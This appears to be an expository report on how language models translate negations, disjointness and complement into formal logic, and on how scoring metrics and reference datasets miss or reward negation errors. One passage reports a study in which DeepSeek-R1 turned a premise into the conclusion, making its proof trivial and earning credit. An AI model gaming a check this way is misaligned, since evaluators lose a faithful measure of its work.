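# How Reliably Language Models Translate Negation, Disjointness and Complement into Formal Logic

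## Negation, disjointness and complement in a formula

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language such as logic. Language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, can do this translation, and a second program, called a solver, can then work out what follows from the formulas. Researchers combine the two because language models that reason in plain English sometimes invent premises or read "if A then B" as "if B then A", while a solver applies the rules of logic correctly. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, point out that the combination moves the risk of error to the translation rather than removing it. If a formula misstates the original sentence, the solver can reach a wrong conclusion even though each of its steps is valid. They list dropped and inverted negations, wrong quantifiers and misused connectives among the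 usual mistranslations.

This report covers how often models get the negations right when they translate into propositional logic, first-order logic or logic programs. It excludes translation into temporal logic, database queries, the proof language Lean and the description logics used for web ontologies.

### A small first-order language

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations. A small signature, or list of symbols, might contain only the predicates Bird and Mammal and the constant polly, which names one animal. Bird(polly) is an atomic formula, the smallest kind of expression that can be true or false. Longer formulas use ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or", which allows both), → ("if ... then") and ↔ ("exactly when"), along with the quantifiers ∀x ("for every x") and ∃x ("there is at least one x").

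Whether a formula is true depends on the situation. A situation, which logicians call a structure, consists of a domain (any non-empty collection of objects) and a choice of which objects are birds, which are mammals and which one is Polly. In some situations an object is both a bird and a mammal, because pure logic does not rule this out. Two formulas are logically equivalent if they are true in exactly the same situations. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true.

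Of the logical symbols, the arrow behaves least like its English counterpart. Bird(x) → Mammal(x) is false only when x is a bird and not a mammal, so it is true of every object that is not a bird. This makes the arrow suitable for translating "every". *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) translates "Tom likes every cat that is red" as ∀x((cat(x) ∧ red(x)) → like(Tom, x)). With ∧ in place of the arrow, the formula would be true only if everything in the domain were a red cat that Tom likes.

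A solver such as Microsoft's Z3 receives only formulas, not the English they were translated from. Suppose a text contains the sentences "No bird is a mammal" and "Polly is a bird", and someone asks whether Polly is a mammal. The correct formulas are ∀x(Bird(x) → ¬Mammal(x)) and Bird(polly), from which the solver derives ¬Mammal(polly), so the answer is "no". If the language model drops the negation and writes ∀x(Bird(x) → Mammal(x)), the solver derives that Polly is a mammal. If the language model moves the negation to the front, as in ¬∀x(Bird(x) → Mammal(x)), the solver can't determine whether Polly is a mammal.

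Here, ¬ is classical negation, so ¬p is true exactly when p is false. Many logic programs instead use default negation, which treats a statement as false when the program cannot prove it.

### Disjointness and complement on two objects

Two classes are disjoint if nothing belongs to both. For birds and mammals the formula is ∀x(Bird(x) → ¬Mammal(x)), which also translates "No bird is a mammal". Two classes are complements if everything in the domain belongs to exactly one of them, which gives ∀x(Bird(x) ↔ ¬Mammal(x)). Complement can also be written with the exclusive "or", ⊕, which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true: ∀x(Bird(x) ⊕ Mammal(x)). Complement is a much stronger claim than disjointness, although the formulas with → and ↔ differ by only one arrowhead.

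Counting the possible situations in a domain of two objects shows the difference. Each object can be only a bird, only a mammal, both, or neither, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 situations, ignoring which object is named Polly. Disjointness rules out "both" for each object, which leaves 3 × 3 = 9. Complement also rules out "neither", which leaves 2 × 2 = 4. "Every bird is a mammal" rules out only "only a bird", so it is true in 9 situations, and its negation, "Not every bird is a mammal", is true in the other 7.

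| Sentence | Formula | True in (of 16) | Polly is a bird. Is she a mammal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bird is a mammal | ∀x(Bird(x) → Mammal(x)) | 9 | yes |
| No bird is a mammal (disjointness) | ∀x(Bird(x) → ¬Mammal(x)) | 9 | no |
| Not every bird is a mammal | ¬∀x(Bird(x) → Mammal(x)) | 7 | unknown |
| Some bird is a mammal | ∃x(Bird(x) ∧ Mammal(x)) | 7 | unknown |
| Everything is either a bird or a mammal, and not both (complement) | ∀x(Bird(x) ↔ ¬Mammal(x)) | 4 | no |

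The last column shows why a test question can miss an error. Disjointness and complement give the same answer about Polly the bird, but they give different answers if we are told only that Polly is not a mammal and asked whether she is a bird. Complement implies that she is, while disjointness also allows her to be a lizard.

Complement also depends on the domain. Every integer is odd or even and none is both, so ∀x(Odd(x) ↔ ¬Even(x)) is true as long as the domain contains only integers. If the domain also contains a parrot, which is neither odd nor even, the formula is false. In a mixed domain, a translator has to restrict the claim to integers: ∀x(Integer(x) → (Odd(x) ↔ ¬Even(x))).

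### Contradictories and contraries

Logicians have had names for these kinds of opposition since Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997) defines two statements as contradictories if they cannot both be true and cannot both be false. Contraries cannot both be true either, but they can both be false. "Every bird is a mammal" and "Not every bird is a mammal" are contradictories, since the first is true in 9 of the 16 situations and the second is true in the other 7. "No bird is a mammal" and "Some bird is a mammal" are also contradictories.

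Aristotle's example of contraries is "Every man is just" and "No man is just", which are both false if some men are just and others are not. In the bird version, this happens in two of the 16 situations, where one bird is a mammal and the other is not. The negation of "Every A is B" is therefore "Not every A is B". A model that writes the negation as "No A is B" has replaced a contradictory with a contrary.

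The modern formulas do not fully preserve the old relation, however. If the domain contains no birds, both conditionals are true of every object, so "Every bird is a mammal" and "No bird is a mammal" are both true. This happens in four of the 16 situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* uses unicorns as its example and concludes that only the contradictory relation remains without the assumption that every class has a member. Anyone who thinks that "Every S is P" requires at least one S can add that requirement as a conjunct, ∀x(S(x) → P(x)) ∧ ∃x S(x), and then the two universal statements cannot both be true. Most English speakers hear such a requirement, according to the Stanford entry on the square, but the standard translation leaves it out.

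The same vocabulary applies to statements about a single object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contradiction* (2006) gives the example of a dog, which cannot be both black and white but may be neither. Each of two contraries entails the negation of the other, but the reverse inference fails. A white dog is not black, but a dog that is not black need not be white. If birds and mammals are disjoint and some things are neither, then "Polly is a bird" and "Polly is a mammal" are contraries. If mammals are instead assumed to be the complement of birds, the two statements are contradictories, and the negation of each also entails the other.

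In ordinary speech, "I don't want to go" usually means "I want not to go", although a person with no wish either way could also say it truthfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Negation* (2015) describes a widespread tendency to strengthen a contradictory into a contrary in this way. The human text from which a model learns English contains many examples of this.

### "Every A is not B"

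An English sentence of the form "Every A is not B" can mean either "No A is B" or "Not every A is B". For example, "Every vote doesn't count", from Attali, Pearl and Scontras (2022), *Corpus evidence for the role of world knowledge in ambiguity reduction*, can mean that no vote counts or that not all votes count. "All that glitters is not gold" has the same form, but people nearly always understand it as "not all".

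The ambiguity concerns scope, the part of a formula to which a negation or a quantifier applies. If "every" has the wider scope, the result is ∀x(A(x) → ¬B(x)), which is disjointness. If "not" has the wider scope, the result is ¬∀x(A(x) → B(x)). Linguists call it surface scope when the operators follow the order of the words, and inverse scope when they do not. Surface scope is the stronger claim in practice. *Higher-Order Logical Reasoning in Preschool Children* illustrates this with "All T-shirts are not dried", which is true on both readings in a scene where every T-shirt is still wet. The surface reading entails the inverse reading only if there is at least one T-shirt, because with no T-shirts the surface formula is true and the inverse formula is false.

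With two objects, the "no" formula and the "not every" formula agree in 10 of the 16 situations. Both are true in five of these and false in the other five. They disagree in the four situations where neither object is A, and in the two where both objects are A but only one is B.

Some sentences of this kind may have no single correct translation, since Attali and her co-authors cite several studies in which adults disagreed considerably about particular ones. Datasets still usually store only one formula per sentence. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) pairs "Every man didn't win" with ∀x(Man(x) → ¬W(x)), and a program that compares translations with this formula alone would reject the other reading.

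Clark and Katz ran into the problem with sentences that lack the word "every". Their system derives the possible readings of a sentence from a hand-written grammar of English and accepts a model's formula if it matches one of them. On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial reasoning puzzles, the system accepted 42 formulas that differed from the dataset's own, all for sentences of the form "As are not B". The dataset has the universal formula, while the models had written ¬∀x(A(x) → B(x)), which the grammar also allows. Clark and Katz concede that a reader would normally take "As are not B" as a claim about As in general, so it seems fair to count these formulas as model errors.

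### Scope, De Morgan's laws and negation normal form

Scope matters just as much in propositional logic, which has no quantifiers. Let p be "Polly is a bird" and q "Polly is a mammal". Of the four combinations of truth values, ¬p ∧ ¬q ("neither a bird nor a mammal") is true only in the one where both statements are false, while ¬(p ∧ q) ("not both a bird and a mammal") is true in the three where at least one is false. Given p, a solver can derive ¬q from ¬(p ∧ q). If it receives ¬p ∧ ¬q by mistake, that formula contradicts p, and every conclusion follows from a contradiction.

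Disjointness applies the "not both" formula to every object: ∀x ¬(Bird(x) ∧ Mammal(x)). If a language model writes ∀x(¬Bird(x) ∧ ¬Mammal(x)), it has wrongly stated that there are no birds and no mammals. For two objects, this error reduces the number of situations the formula allows from 9 to 1.

De Morgan's laws state how a negation passes through "and" and "or":

- ¬(p ∧ q) is equivalent to ¬p ∨ ¬q
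- ¬(p ∨ q) is equivalent to ¬p ∧ ¬q

Moving a negation inside a conjunction or disjunction changes "and" to "or" and vice versa. Quantifiers follow the same pattern, since "for every" works like a long "and" over the domain and "there is" like a long "or". So for any formula φ, ¬∀x φ is equivalent to ∃x ¬φ, and ¬∃x φ is equivalent to ∀x ¬φ.

Repeated use of these laws brings any formula into negation normal form, in which ¬ stands only directly in front of atomic formulas. For example, "Not every bird is a mammal" is ¬∀x(Bird(x) → Mammal(x)). Rewriting the arrow as an "or" gives ¬∀x(¬Bird(x) ∨ Mammal(x)), and moving the negation past the quantifier gives ∃x ¬(¬Bird(x) ∨ Mammal(x)). Applying De Morgan's second law and cancelling the double negation then gives ∃x(Bird(x) ∧ ¬Mammal(x)), "Some bird is not a mammal". The negation of the sentence about Tom becomes ∃x(cat(x) ∧ red(x) ∧ ¬like(Tom,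 x)), "There is a red cat that Tom does not like".

Two formulas can be equivalent even if they have different connectives, quantifiers and numbers of negations, so a "not" in an unexpected place does not prove that a translation is wrong. Converting formulas to negation normal form does not always make equivalent ones identical. For example, p ∧ (q ∨ r) and (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) are equivalent, and both are already in negation normal form.

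Some differences in scope affect whether a sentence is true only when a description fits nothing. Bertrand Russell's example was "The king of France is not bald". If the negation has narrow scope, the sentence means that there is exactly one king of France and he is not bald, which is false because France has no king. If the negation has wide scope, the sentence means that it is not the case that there is exactly one king of France and he is bald, which is true.

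### Choosing the symbols and writing the formula

The examples so far came with a signature, but a model given only an English sentence has to invent one. In 2025, Brunello and colleagues proposed treating this as a separate step, called ontology extraction, in which the model chooses predicates and constants and states what each one means. The next step, logical translation, is to write the formula using those symbols.

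*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a later survey by largely the same group (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), sets out the idea in more detail. In the survey, an ontology has a signature, a labelling that assigns an English meaning to each symbol, and a theory, which is a possibly empty set of background axioms. The labelling is necessary because a suggestive name has no logical force, so replacing Bird with P throughout a formula does not change the solver's results. The survey's example of a background axiom is a disjointness statement, ∀x(Cube(x) → ¬Tet(x)), which means that no cube is a tetrahedron. Without this axiom, a solver given that an object is a cube cannot conclude that it is not a tetrahedron. Such facts are obvious to a reader, and texts often leave them unstated.

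One sentence can fit several ontologies. For "Every student passed some exam" the survey offers these formulas, among others:

- ∀x(Student(x) → ∃y(Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
- ∀x(Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))

Both formulas are acceptable, but a solver that compares them as they stand will report that they are not equivalent. No axiom connects their symbols, so the solver can find a situation in which a student has passed an exam but the predicate PassedSomeExam is true of nobody. Adding the axiom ∀x(PassedSomeExam(x) ↔ ∃y(Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))) would make the formulas equivalent, but somebody would have to supply it. Without it, the result "not equivalent" does not distinguish a difference in vocabulary from a difference in logic.

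The choice of symbols also affects how many chances a model has to misplace a negation. In the coarser vocabulary, "Some student passed no exam" is ∃x(Student(x) ∧ ¬PassedSomeExam(x)), with one obvious place for the ¬. In the finer vocabulary, it is ∃x(Student(x) ∧ ¬∃y(Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))). If a model instead puts the ¬ directly before Passed, the result is ∃x(Student(x) ∧ ∃y(Exam(y) ∧ ¬Passed(x, y))), which means only that there is an exam that some student did not pass.

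A predicate can also have a negation built into its meaning. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), an audit of two datasets of sentences paired with formulas, includes the ontology for a story about a school club. In it, the symbol InActive means "is inactive", and its negated form means "is not inactive". If the ontology also contained Active, a solver would treat the two predicates as unrelated, and a person could be both or neither unless the axiom ∀x(InActive(x) ↔ ¬Active(x)) were added.

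When φ and φ′ use the same signature, a solver can compare them automatically. It looks for a situation that makes ¬(φ ↔ φ′) true, meaning one in which the two formulas have different truth values. If none exists, they are equivalent. The search covers domains of every size, so the solver cannot list the cases as in the count above, and for some first-order formulas it may stop without an answer. This is usually a minor problem for the short formulas that translate single sentences.

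A sentence can be ambiguous even when the ontology is fixed. The audit counts a sentence as ambiguous if several non-equivalent formulas over the same symbols are defensible. "Some pets are not mammals" qualifies because "some" with a plural noun may require at least one such pet or at least two. "Every A is not B" also qualifies, since both of its readings use the same A and B.

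## How scoring methods treat a wrong negation

Most studies score a translation by comparing the model's formula with a reference formula that the dataset treats as correct. A solver can check whether the two are logically equivalent, or a program can count the truth-table rows on which they agree (the LE score) or measure how much their symbols overlap as text (BLEU). Entailment-label scoring uses no reference formulas. It gives a solver the whole translated text and checks whether the solver answers a question correctly. A formula that means the opposite of the sentence can score zero on one of these measures and nearly the maximum on another.

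The equivalence score is 1 if the solver finds the two formulas equivalent and 0 otherwise, and a model's result is its average score over the dataset. A negation error that changes the meaning therefore reduces a formula's score to 0, but an unusually placed "not" that preserves the meaning doesn't lower it. In their survey, Brunello and colleagues recommend equivalence as the only metric for comparing formulas directly, provided the model receives the symbols and their meanings in advance.

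### The LE score

Yang, Xiong and colleagues introduced the LE score in *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models* (2023). They were training LogicLLaMA, a small model that translates sentences into logic and corrects a larger model's formulas, and they needed a reward that rises as a formula gets closer to the reference. A yes-or-no verdict cannot provide this. "LE" stands for "logical equivalence", but two formulas can score high without being equivalent.

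The program first lists the literals of each formula, meaning its smallest parts, such as Bird(x). It pairs literals from the two formulas by how similar their names are, and adds dummy literals if one formula has fewer. It then ignores the quantifiers, treats every literal as a true-or-false variable and writes out the truth table. The score is the share of rows on which the two formulas have the same value.

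Suppose a sentence states a rule with n conditions and a negative conclusion, C₁ ∧ ... ∧ Cₙ → ¬D, but the model drops the "not" and writes C₁ ∧ ... ∧ Cₙ → D. The truth table for the n conditions and D has 2ⁿ⁺¹ rows. Both rules are true on every row where a condition is false, because an implication with a false left side is true. They disagree only on the two rows where every condition is true, one with D true and one with D false. The fraction of rows on which they agree is therefore 1 − 2/2ⁿ⁺¹, or 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

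| Conditions (n) | Rows | Rows that disagree | LE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 64 | 2 | about 0.97 |

"A red, spotted mushroom is not edible" has three conditions: the thing is a mushroom, it is red and it is spotted. A model that translates it as "A red, spotted mushroom is edible" scores 0.875. The two rules disagree about every red, spotted mushroom, but most rows of the truth table describe other things, and the rules agree on those rows. A reversed conclusion therefore lowers the score less when a rule has more conditions.

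This calculation assumes that the program evaluates ¬ as a logical operator. But Yang and colleagues' grammar also counts ¬Mammal(x) as a single literal, and they do not specify whether the ¬ becomes part of the variable. If it does, the program could pair ¬Mammal(x) with Mammal(x) and give full marks to a translation that drops the negation.

The same grammar allows quantifiers only at the start of a formula, and a formula the program cannot parse scores zero. If a model translated "Not every bird is a mammal" correctly as ¬∀x(Bird(x) → Mammal(x)), it would therefore score zero, whereas the equivalent ∃x(Bird(x) ∧ ¬Mammal(x)) would get full marks.

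In their 2025 study, Brunello and colleagues call the score fundamentally flawed and illustrate this with the sentence "Every country located in EU is an EU country". The reference and a model's formula are:

- ∀x(Country(x) ∧ InEU(x) → EUCountry(x))
- ∀y(CountryInEU(y) → EUCountry(y))

The model's formula is a defensible translation that uses coarser predicates. The program pairs InEU with CountryInEU and Country with a dummy. The formulas then agree on seven of the eight truth-table rows, so the translation scores 0.875, the same as the reversed mushroom rule. They disagree on the row where CountryInEU is true and Country is false. Nothing can be an EU country without being a country, but the table includes this row because it treats the literals as independent.

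Quantifier errors do not lower the LE score, because the program ignores quantifiers. Brunello and colleagues point out that if a model writes ∃x instead of ∀x in the first formula above, the score stays at 1, although the two formulas mean different things.

### BLEU

BLEU was designed for translation between human languages. For each length from one to four tokens, it computes the share of token sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, reduced if the output is shorter than the reference. Brunello and colleagues got a BLEU score of only 0.18 for the formula about EU countries, partly because the model used the variable y where the reference has x. This makes no logical difference, but changing y to x would more than double the score.

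A dropped negation, by contrast, removes a single token. The table below shows how all four methods score some possible translations of "No bird is a mammal", with ∀x(Bird(x) → ¬Mammal(x)) as the reference. For BLEU, every name, bracket and logical symbol counts as one token. In the last column, the text also includes "Polly is a bird", and the question is whether Polly is a mammal.

| Model's formula | Equivalent? | LE | BLEU | Answer about Polly |
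|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∀x ¬(Bird(x) ∧ Mammal(x)) | yes | 1 | 0.58 | no (right) |
| ∀x(Bird(x) → Mammal(x)) | no | 0.5 | 0.79 | yes (wrong) |
| ¬∀x(Bird(x) → Mammal(x)) | no | 0.5 if parsed | 0.80 | unknown (wrong) |
| ∀x(Bird(x) ↔ ¬Mammal(x)) | no | 0.75 | 0.78 | no (right) |
| ∃x(Bird(x) → ¬Mammal(x)) | no | 1 | 0.92 | unknown (wrong) |

The only correct formula in the table has the lowest BLEU score. The formula that means "Every bird is a mammal" scores 0.79. The highest-scoring formula uses the wrong quantifier, so it is true as long as at least one thing is not a bird.

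Such scores can also affect what a model learns. LogicLLaMA was trained with a reward that was 70% LE score and 30% BLEU. The mushroom rule with its "not" missing would get about 0.88 out of 1, so training would have rewarded the model only slightly more for including the "not".

### Agreement with the solver

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivity and Alignment of FOL Closeness Metrics*, altered reference formulas and measured how far each score fell. They took 1,689 formulas from FOLIO, a collection of short logical stories written by people, and 1,000 from MALLS, a set of sentences and formulas that GPT-4 generated. To test negation, they removed it from negated predicates and added it to the others, so that ∀x(¬W(x, C) → A(x, C)) became ∀x(W(x, C) → ¬A(x, C)). This usually changes a formula's meaning, but not always. For example, A ⊕ B is equivalent to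 ¬A ⊕ ¬B.

| Score after the negations were flipped | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| LE | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| BLEU | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Smatch++ | 0.38 | 0.09 |

BERTScore compares texts using a language model's internal representations, and its score barely changes when a negation is wrong. Smatch++ compares the formulas as graphs, and its score changes the most. Swapping the quantifiers instead left the average LE score at 0.97 on FOLIO and 0.99 on MALLS.

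Thatikonda and colleagues nevertheless recommend BERTScore, alone or combined with other scores. They base this on a separate test in which GPT-4o wrote three formulas for each sentence and another model, o3-mini, ranked them by closeness to the reference. BERTScore came closest to o3-mini's ranking, and the LE score was furthest from it.

But such a ranking can depend on wording as much as on logic. In one of the published examples, the reference's conclusion is that a person is not aware that caffeine is a drug, and all three candidates have the opposite conclusion. Three human annotators still ranked the candidates in the same order. The result with flipped formulas is more relevant to detecting wrong negations, and it counts against BERTScore.

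Brunello and colleagues measured how well BLEU and LE scores correlate with a solver's results on real translations. Four models translated 159 sentences from a collection of logic exercises and 1,565 from FOLIO, using symbols supplied in advance. The solver, Z3, then checked each formula against the reference. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation between the score and Z3's result, and 0 would mean none.

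| Correlation with equivalence | Logic exercises | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.49 to 0.66 | 0.80 to 0.83 |
| LE | 0.44 to 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.64 |

BLEU does surprisingly well on FOLIO, better than the score designed for logic. It probably helped that the models had to use the reference's predicates and so could not lose points for choosing different names. FOLIO's formulas are also shorter, averaging 1.8 logical operators compared with 2.6 in the exercises, so there are fewer ways to write the same thing. The correlation is likely to be lower when models invent their own predicates.

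The LE score also barely separates the models. Its average was between 0.91 and 0.94 for every model on both datasets, while the share of formulas that Z3 accepted ranged from 72% to 94%. On FOLIO, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.92 even though more than a quarter of its formulas were not equivalent to the reference, so an average LE score should not be read as the percentage of correct translations.

### Entailment labels

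*FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) scores translations by the answers they lead to, without comparing formulas. Each FOLIO story has about five premises and several conclusions, each labeled True, False or Unknown. The model translates the whole story, an inference engine works out what follows, and the score is the share of conclusions that get the right label. The model can choose any predicates, as long as it uses them consistently. The method also measures what most users of such a system want, a correct answer. *FOLIO* leaves "a more reliable metric" to future work.

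Whether a negation error affects the label depends on the question. One FOLIO story lists six types of wild turkey and says that Tom is a wild turkey but not an Eastern, Osceola or Gould's one. It adds that he is "neither a Merriam's wild turkey, nor a Rio Grande wild turkey". The story has three conclusions:

- Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey (True)
- Tom is an Eastern wild turkey (False)
- Joey is a wild turkey (Unknown)

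Suppose a model translates "neither ... nor" as "not both", ¬(Merriams(tom) ∧ RioGrande(tom)). Tom could then be a Merriam's turkey, so the engine cannot derive that he is Ocellated, and the first label changes to Unknown. The other two labels do not depend on that premise and stay correct, so the model still scores two out of three despite the mistranslation.

Some errors leave the label unchanged because they cancel out. Suppose a text says "No bird is a mammal" and "Polly is a bird", and the conclusion is "Polly is not a mammal". The correct label is True. If the model drops the "not" from both the premise and the conclusion, it produces:

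- ∀x(Bird(x) → Mammal(x))
- Bird(polly)
- Mammal(polly), as the conclusion

The conclusion also follows from these premises, so the label is again True, and the model gets full marks even though Polly is a mammal in its translation.

This works for texts of any length. If a model reverses a predicate everywhere, so that Mammal(x) and ¬Mammal(x) change places in every formula, the same conclusions still follow. Any counterexample to the original inference becomes a counterexample to the reversed one when its mammals are made non-mammals and vice versa. The reversed formulas would be a correct translation if the symbol Mammal meant "is not a mammal". The solver does not use the symbol's meaning, so the formulas are wrong only if that meaning has been stated.

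An inconsistent reversal is easier to catch. Suppose the text also includes "Every mammal has hair", the model translates it correctly, and a second question asks whether Polly has hair. The answer should be Unknown, but the faulty premises imply that she does. Asking several questions per text therefore makes the test stronger, particularly if the questions depend on different premises.

Errors in the label also occur in the other direction, when a faithful translation leads to a wrong answer. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 reasoning problems, 203 of them from FOLIO. The models wrote their formulas in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but the labels work the same way.

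In one story, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were the conclusion, which made the proof trivial, and reported the correct label, True. GPT-5 kept Tokyo distinct from the last summer Olympics and could therefore prove the conclusion only by assuming it. It reported Uncertain, which counts as wrong, so scoring by label favours the less faithful translation here.

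Kim and colleagues also examined 124 cases in which a model translated and proved in a single pass and reached a wrong definite answer. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, rated the translation faithful in 95 of them. It missed the altered premise about the Olympics, so the true number may be lower, but a wrong answer is still weak evidence of a mistranslation.

A wrong translation can still produce the correct label. If a model uses different predicates in every formula, the premises neither prove nor refute the conclusion, so the answer is always Unknown. Unknown is the correct label for 69 of the 203 FOLIO problems in this study, or 34%.

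Brunello and colleagues object that the label test gives the same result whether one sentence is wrong or all of them are. This also makes its scores hard to compare with scores for single sentences. If a model translated 90% of sentences correctly and its errors fell at random, about 53% of stories with five premises and one conclusion would have no errors (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

GPT-4's published results on FOLIO show this kind of gap. Without examples in the prompt, it got about 52% of the labels right in Han and colleagues' test, but its average LE score was 0.80 in Yang and colleagues' test. The two scores do not contradict each other because they measure different things.

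### What strict equivalence costs

Testing for equivalence avoids these problems because it counts every logical sign in every sentence, but it gives no partial credit. FOLIO contains the sentence "If a song is not 'Perfect', Sam will never play it", with the reference ∀x(¬Be(x, perfect) → ¬Play(sam, x)). Brunello and colleagues report that o3-mini wrote ∀x((Song(x) ∧ ¬Be(x, perfect)) → ¬Play(sam, x)). Both negations are in the right place, and the added Song(x) brings the formula closer to the English. It still scores 0, the same as a formula meaning that Sam plays every song that is not 'Perfect'. The reference is arguably at fault, but a solver cannot detect this.

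The method also requires the two formulas to use the same signature. Otherwise, a program has to guess which predicates correspond. The survey by Brunello and colleagues describes a system that matches names by their spelling, which fails when two synonyms look different or when one name stands for two concepts. Matching by spelling is especially risky for negation, because "Active" and "Inactive" differ by only two letters. Giving the model the symbols removes the guesswork, but the model then no longer has to choose a suitable vocabulary. A high equivalence score therefore shows only that it can write formulas with the vocabulary it was given.

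Even when two formulas use the same symbols, they may be equivalent only given a background axiom. For example, Cube(a) and Cube(a) ∧ ¬Tet(a) score 0 against each other unless the solver is given the axiom that no cube is a tetrahedron.

Ambiguous sentences such as "Every vote doesn't count" are harder to score, since a legitimate reading scores 0 if the dataset stores the other one. A dataset could store several references and accept a match with any of them, but it would then also accept some formulas that a reader would reject in context, like the 42 that Clark and Katz's grammar accepted.

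An equivalence score does not show why a formula failed. The score is 0 whether the cause is a missing "not", a wrong quantifier or an extra condition. If the references are correct and the sentences unambiguous, the share of non-equivalent formulas is an upper limit on the share with a negation error that changes the meaning. If 80% of a model's formulas are equivalent to the references, at most 20% contain such an error, and finding the actual figure requires someone to sort the failures by type.

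## Accuracy on sentences with reference formulas

Researchers have scored language models mainly against reference formulas from FOLIO, MALLS and the Grade Grinder Corpus. The best models match most of the references, and many of the mismatches come from errors in the references.

### How the references were written and checked

Schoelkopf and colleagues spent 980 hours making FOLIO's 487 stories. Computer science students and researchers wrote the sentences and their formulas. For 304 stories, they took their ideas from random Wikipedia pages. The other 183 began as abstract templates, which the team built by chaining valid syllogisms. The writers then replaced the placeholders with real nouns and phrases.

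Reviewers removed ambiguities where they could and added common-sense premises that the formulas needed, such as the fact that "located in" is transitive. An inference engine then checked the formulas' syntax and whether they led to the stored labels. This check can miss a wrong negation that leaves the label unchanged.

MALLS is much larger and less carefully checked. GPT-4 wrote both the sentences and the formulas, 34,000 pairs in the first version. One program discarded formulas it could not parse, and another rejected pairs in which too few of the formula's terms appeared in the sentence. The second check cannot catch a dropped "not", because the terms stay the same. Yang and colleagues did not rigorously check whether the formulas matched the sentences, and they recommended using the pairs for training and a more reliable dataset for evaluation.

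A later version has a test set of 1,000 pairs checked by people, but the annotation guidelines were faulty. Brunello and colleagues (2025) point out that annotators could accept either ∀ or ∃ if the sentence had no explicit quantifier such as "every" or "some". For "A turtle has a shell and can swim", the guidelines even approve ∃x(Turtle(x) → Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)), which is true whenever the domain contains something that is not a turtle.

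The Grade Grinder Corpus contains over 4.5 million answers that 55,000 students submitted between 2001 and 2010 to Grade Grinder, an automatic marking system for logic courses. The students translated the sentences in 274 exercises into logic. 222 of the exercises describe Tarski's World, a simple world of cubes, tetrahedra and dodecahedra, and the rest are about pets or numbers. Instructors validated the correct formulas with an automatic tool. The corpus is not public, so models are less likely to have seen its answers during training.

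### How students do

As a human comparison, *Evaluating Automatic Difficulty Estimation of Logic Formalization Exercises* (Mayn and van Deemter, 2022) reports that 70% of the students' first attempts were correct. The figure for all attempts is 83.4%, but students could try again after the system had marked an answer wrong.

Difficulty varied widely between exercises. On the first try, 93% of students correctly translated "There are exactly 3 cubes", probably because their textbook works through the same sentence with two cubes. Only 65% were right about a sentence meaning that Max fed Folly at 2 pm, but if he gave her to Claire then, she was not hungry five minutes later. The correct structure is Fed ∧ (Gave → ¬Hungry). The most common wrong answer was (Fed ∧ Gave) → ¬Hungry, which has the ¬ in the right place but does not imply that Max fed Folly.

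Mayn and van Deemter also trained a program to predict an exercise's difficulty from 11 features, including the presence of negation words. The number of quantifiers was by far the most useful feature, followed by differences in word order between sentence and formula. Negation and the other features added little. An earlier study of 20 of the sentences found that students most often reversed the two sides of a conditional or wrote → where ↔ was correct. The second mistake would turn a statement of complement into one of disjointness.

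### Models with the symbols supplied

The 2025 test by Brunello and colleagues used 159 logic exercises from the Grade Grinder Corpus and 1,565 premises from the training portion of FOLIO. It left out FOLIO premises whose references contain an exclusive "or". The researchers wrote the ontologies by hand, one for all the Grade Grinder sentences and one for each FOLIO story. The prompt contained no sample translations, and each model translated every sentence five times. The table shows the average share of formulas that Z3 found equivalent to the references.

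| Model | Grade Grinder | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 72% |

All four models scored above the students' 70% on the Grade Grinder sentences. The comparison is only rough, because the students were still learning logic and their 70% covers all 274 exercises. Some of the exercises also came with a picture of the scene or a partly completed formula.

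The models did worse on FOLIO even though its formulas are simpler. Only 3% of them have four or more logical operators, compared with 19% in the Grade Grinder set, and 14% are atomic formulas with no operators. Brunello and colleagues suspected errors in the reference formulas, so they read the 302 FOLIO sentences that GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini had both failed in all five runs. They found that the reference was wrong in 93 cases. If o3-mini's formulas were correct in all 93, its score on FOLIO should have been about 86%.

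Several of the published examples are errors of negation in the reference:

| Sentence | Reference (shortened) | Meaning of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Each building is tall" | ∀x(Building(x) → ¬Tall(x)) | No building is tall |
| "All students not in summer camp do not have class during the weekend" | ∀x(SummerCamp(x) → NoClass(x)) | Those in summer camp have no class |
| "If K is not beneficial to people and also not an apple ..." | ¬(Benefit(k) ∧ Apple(k)) → ... | If K is not both beneficial and an apple ... |
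| "neither an entrepreneur nor a person who hates working for others" | ¬Entrepreneurs(m) ∨ ¬HateWorking(m) | At least one of the two descriptions is false |

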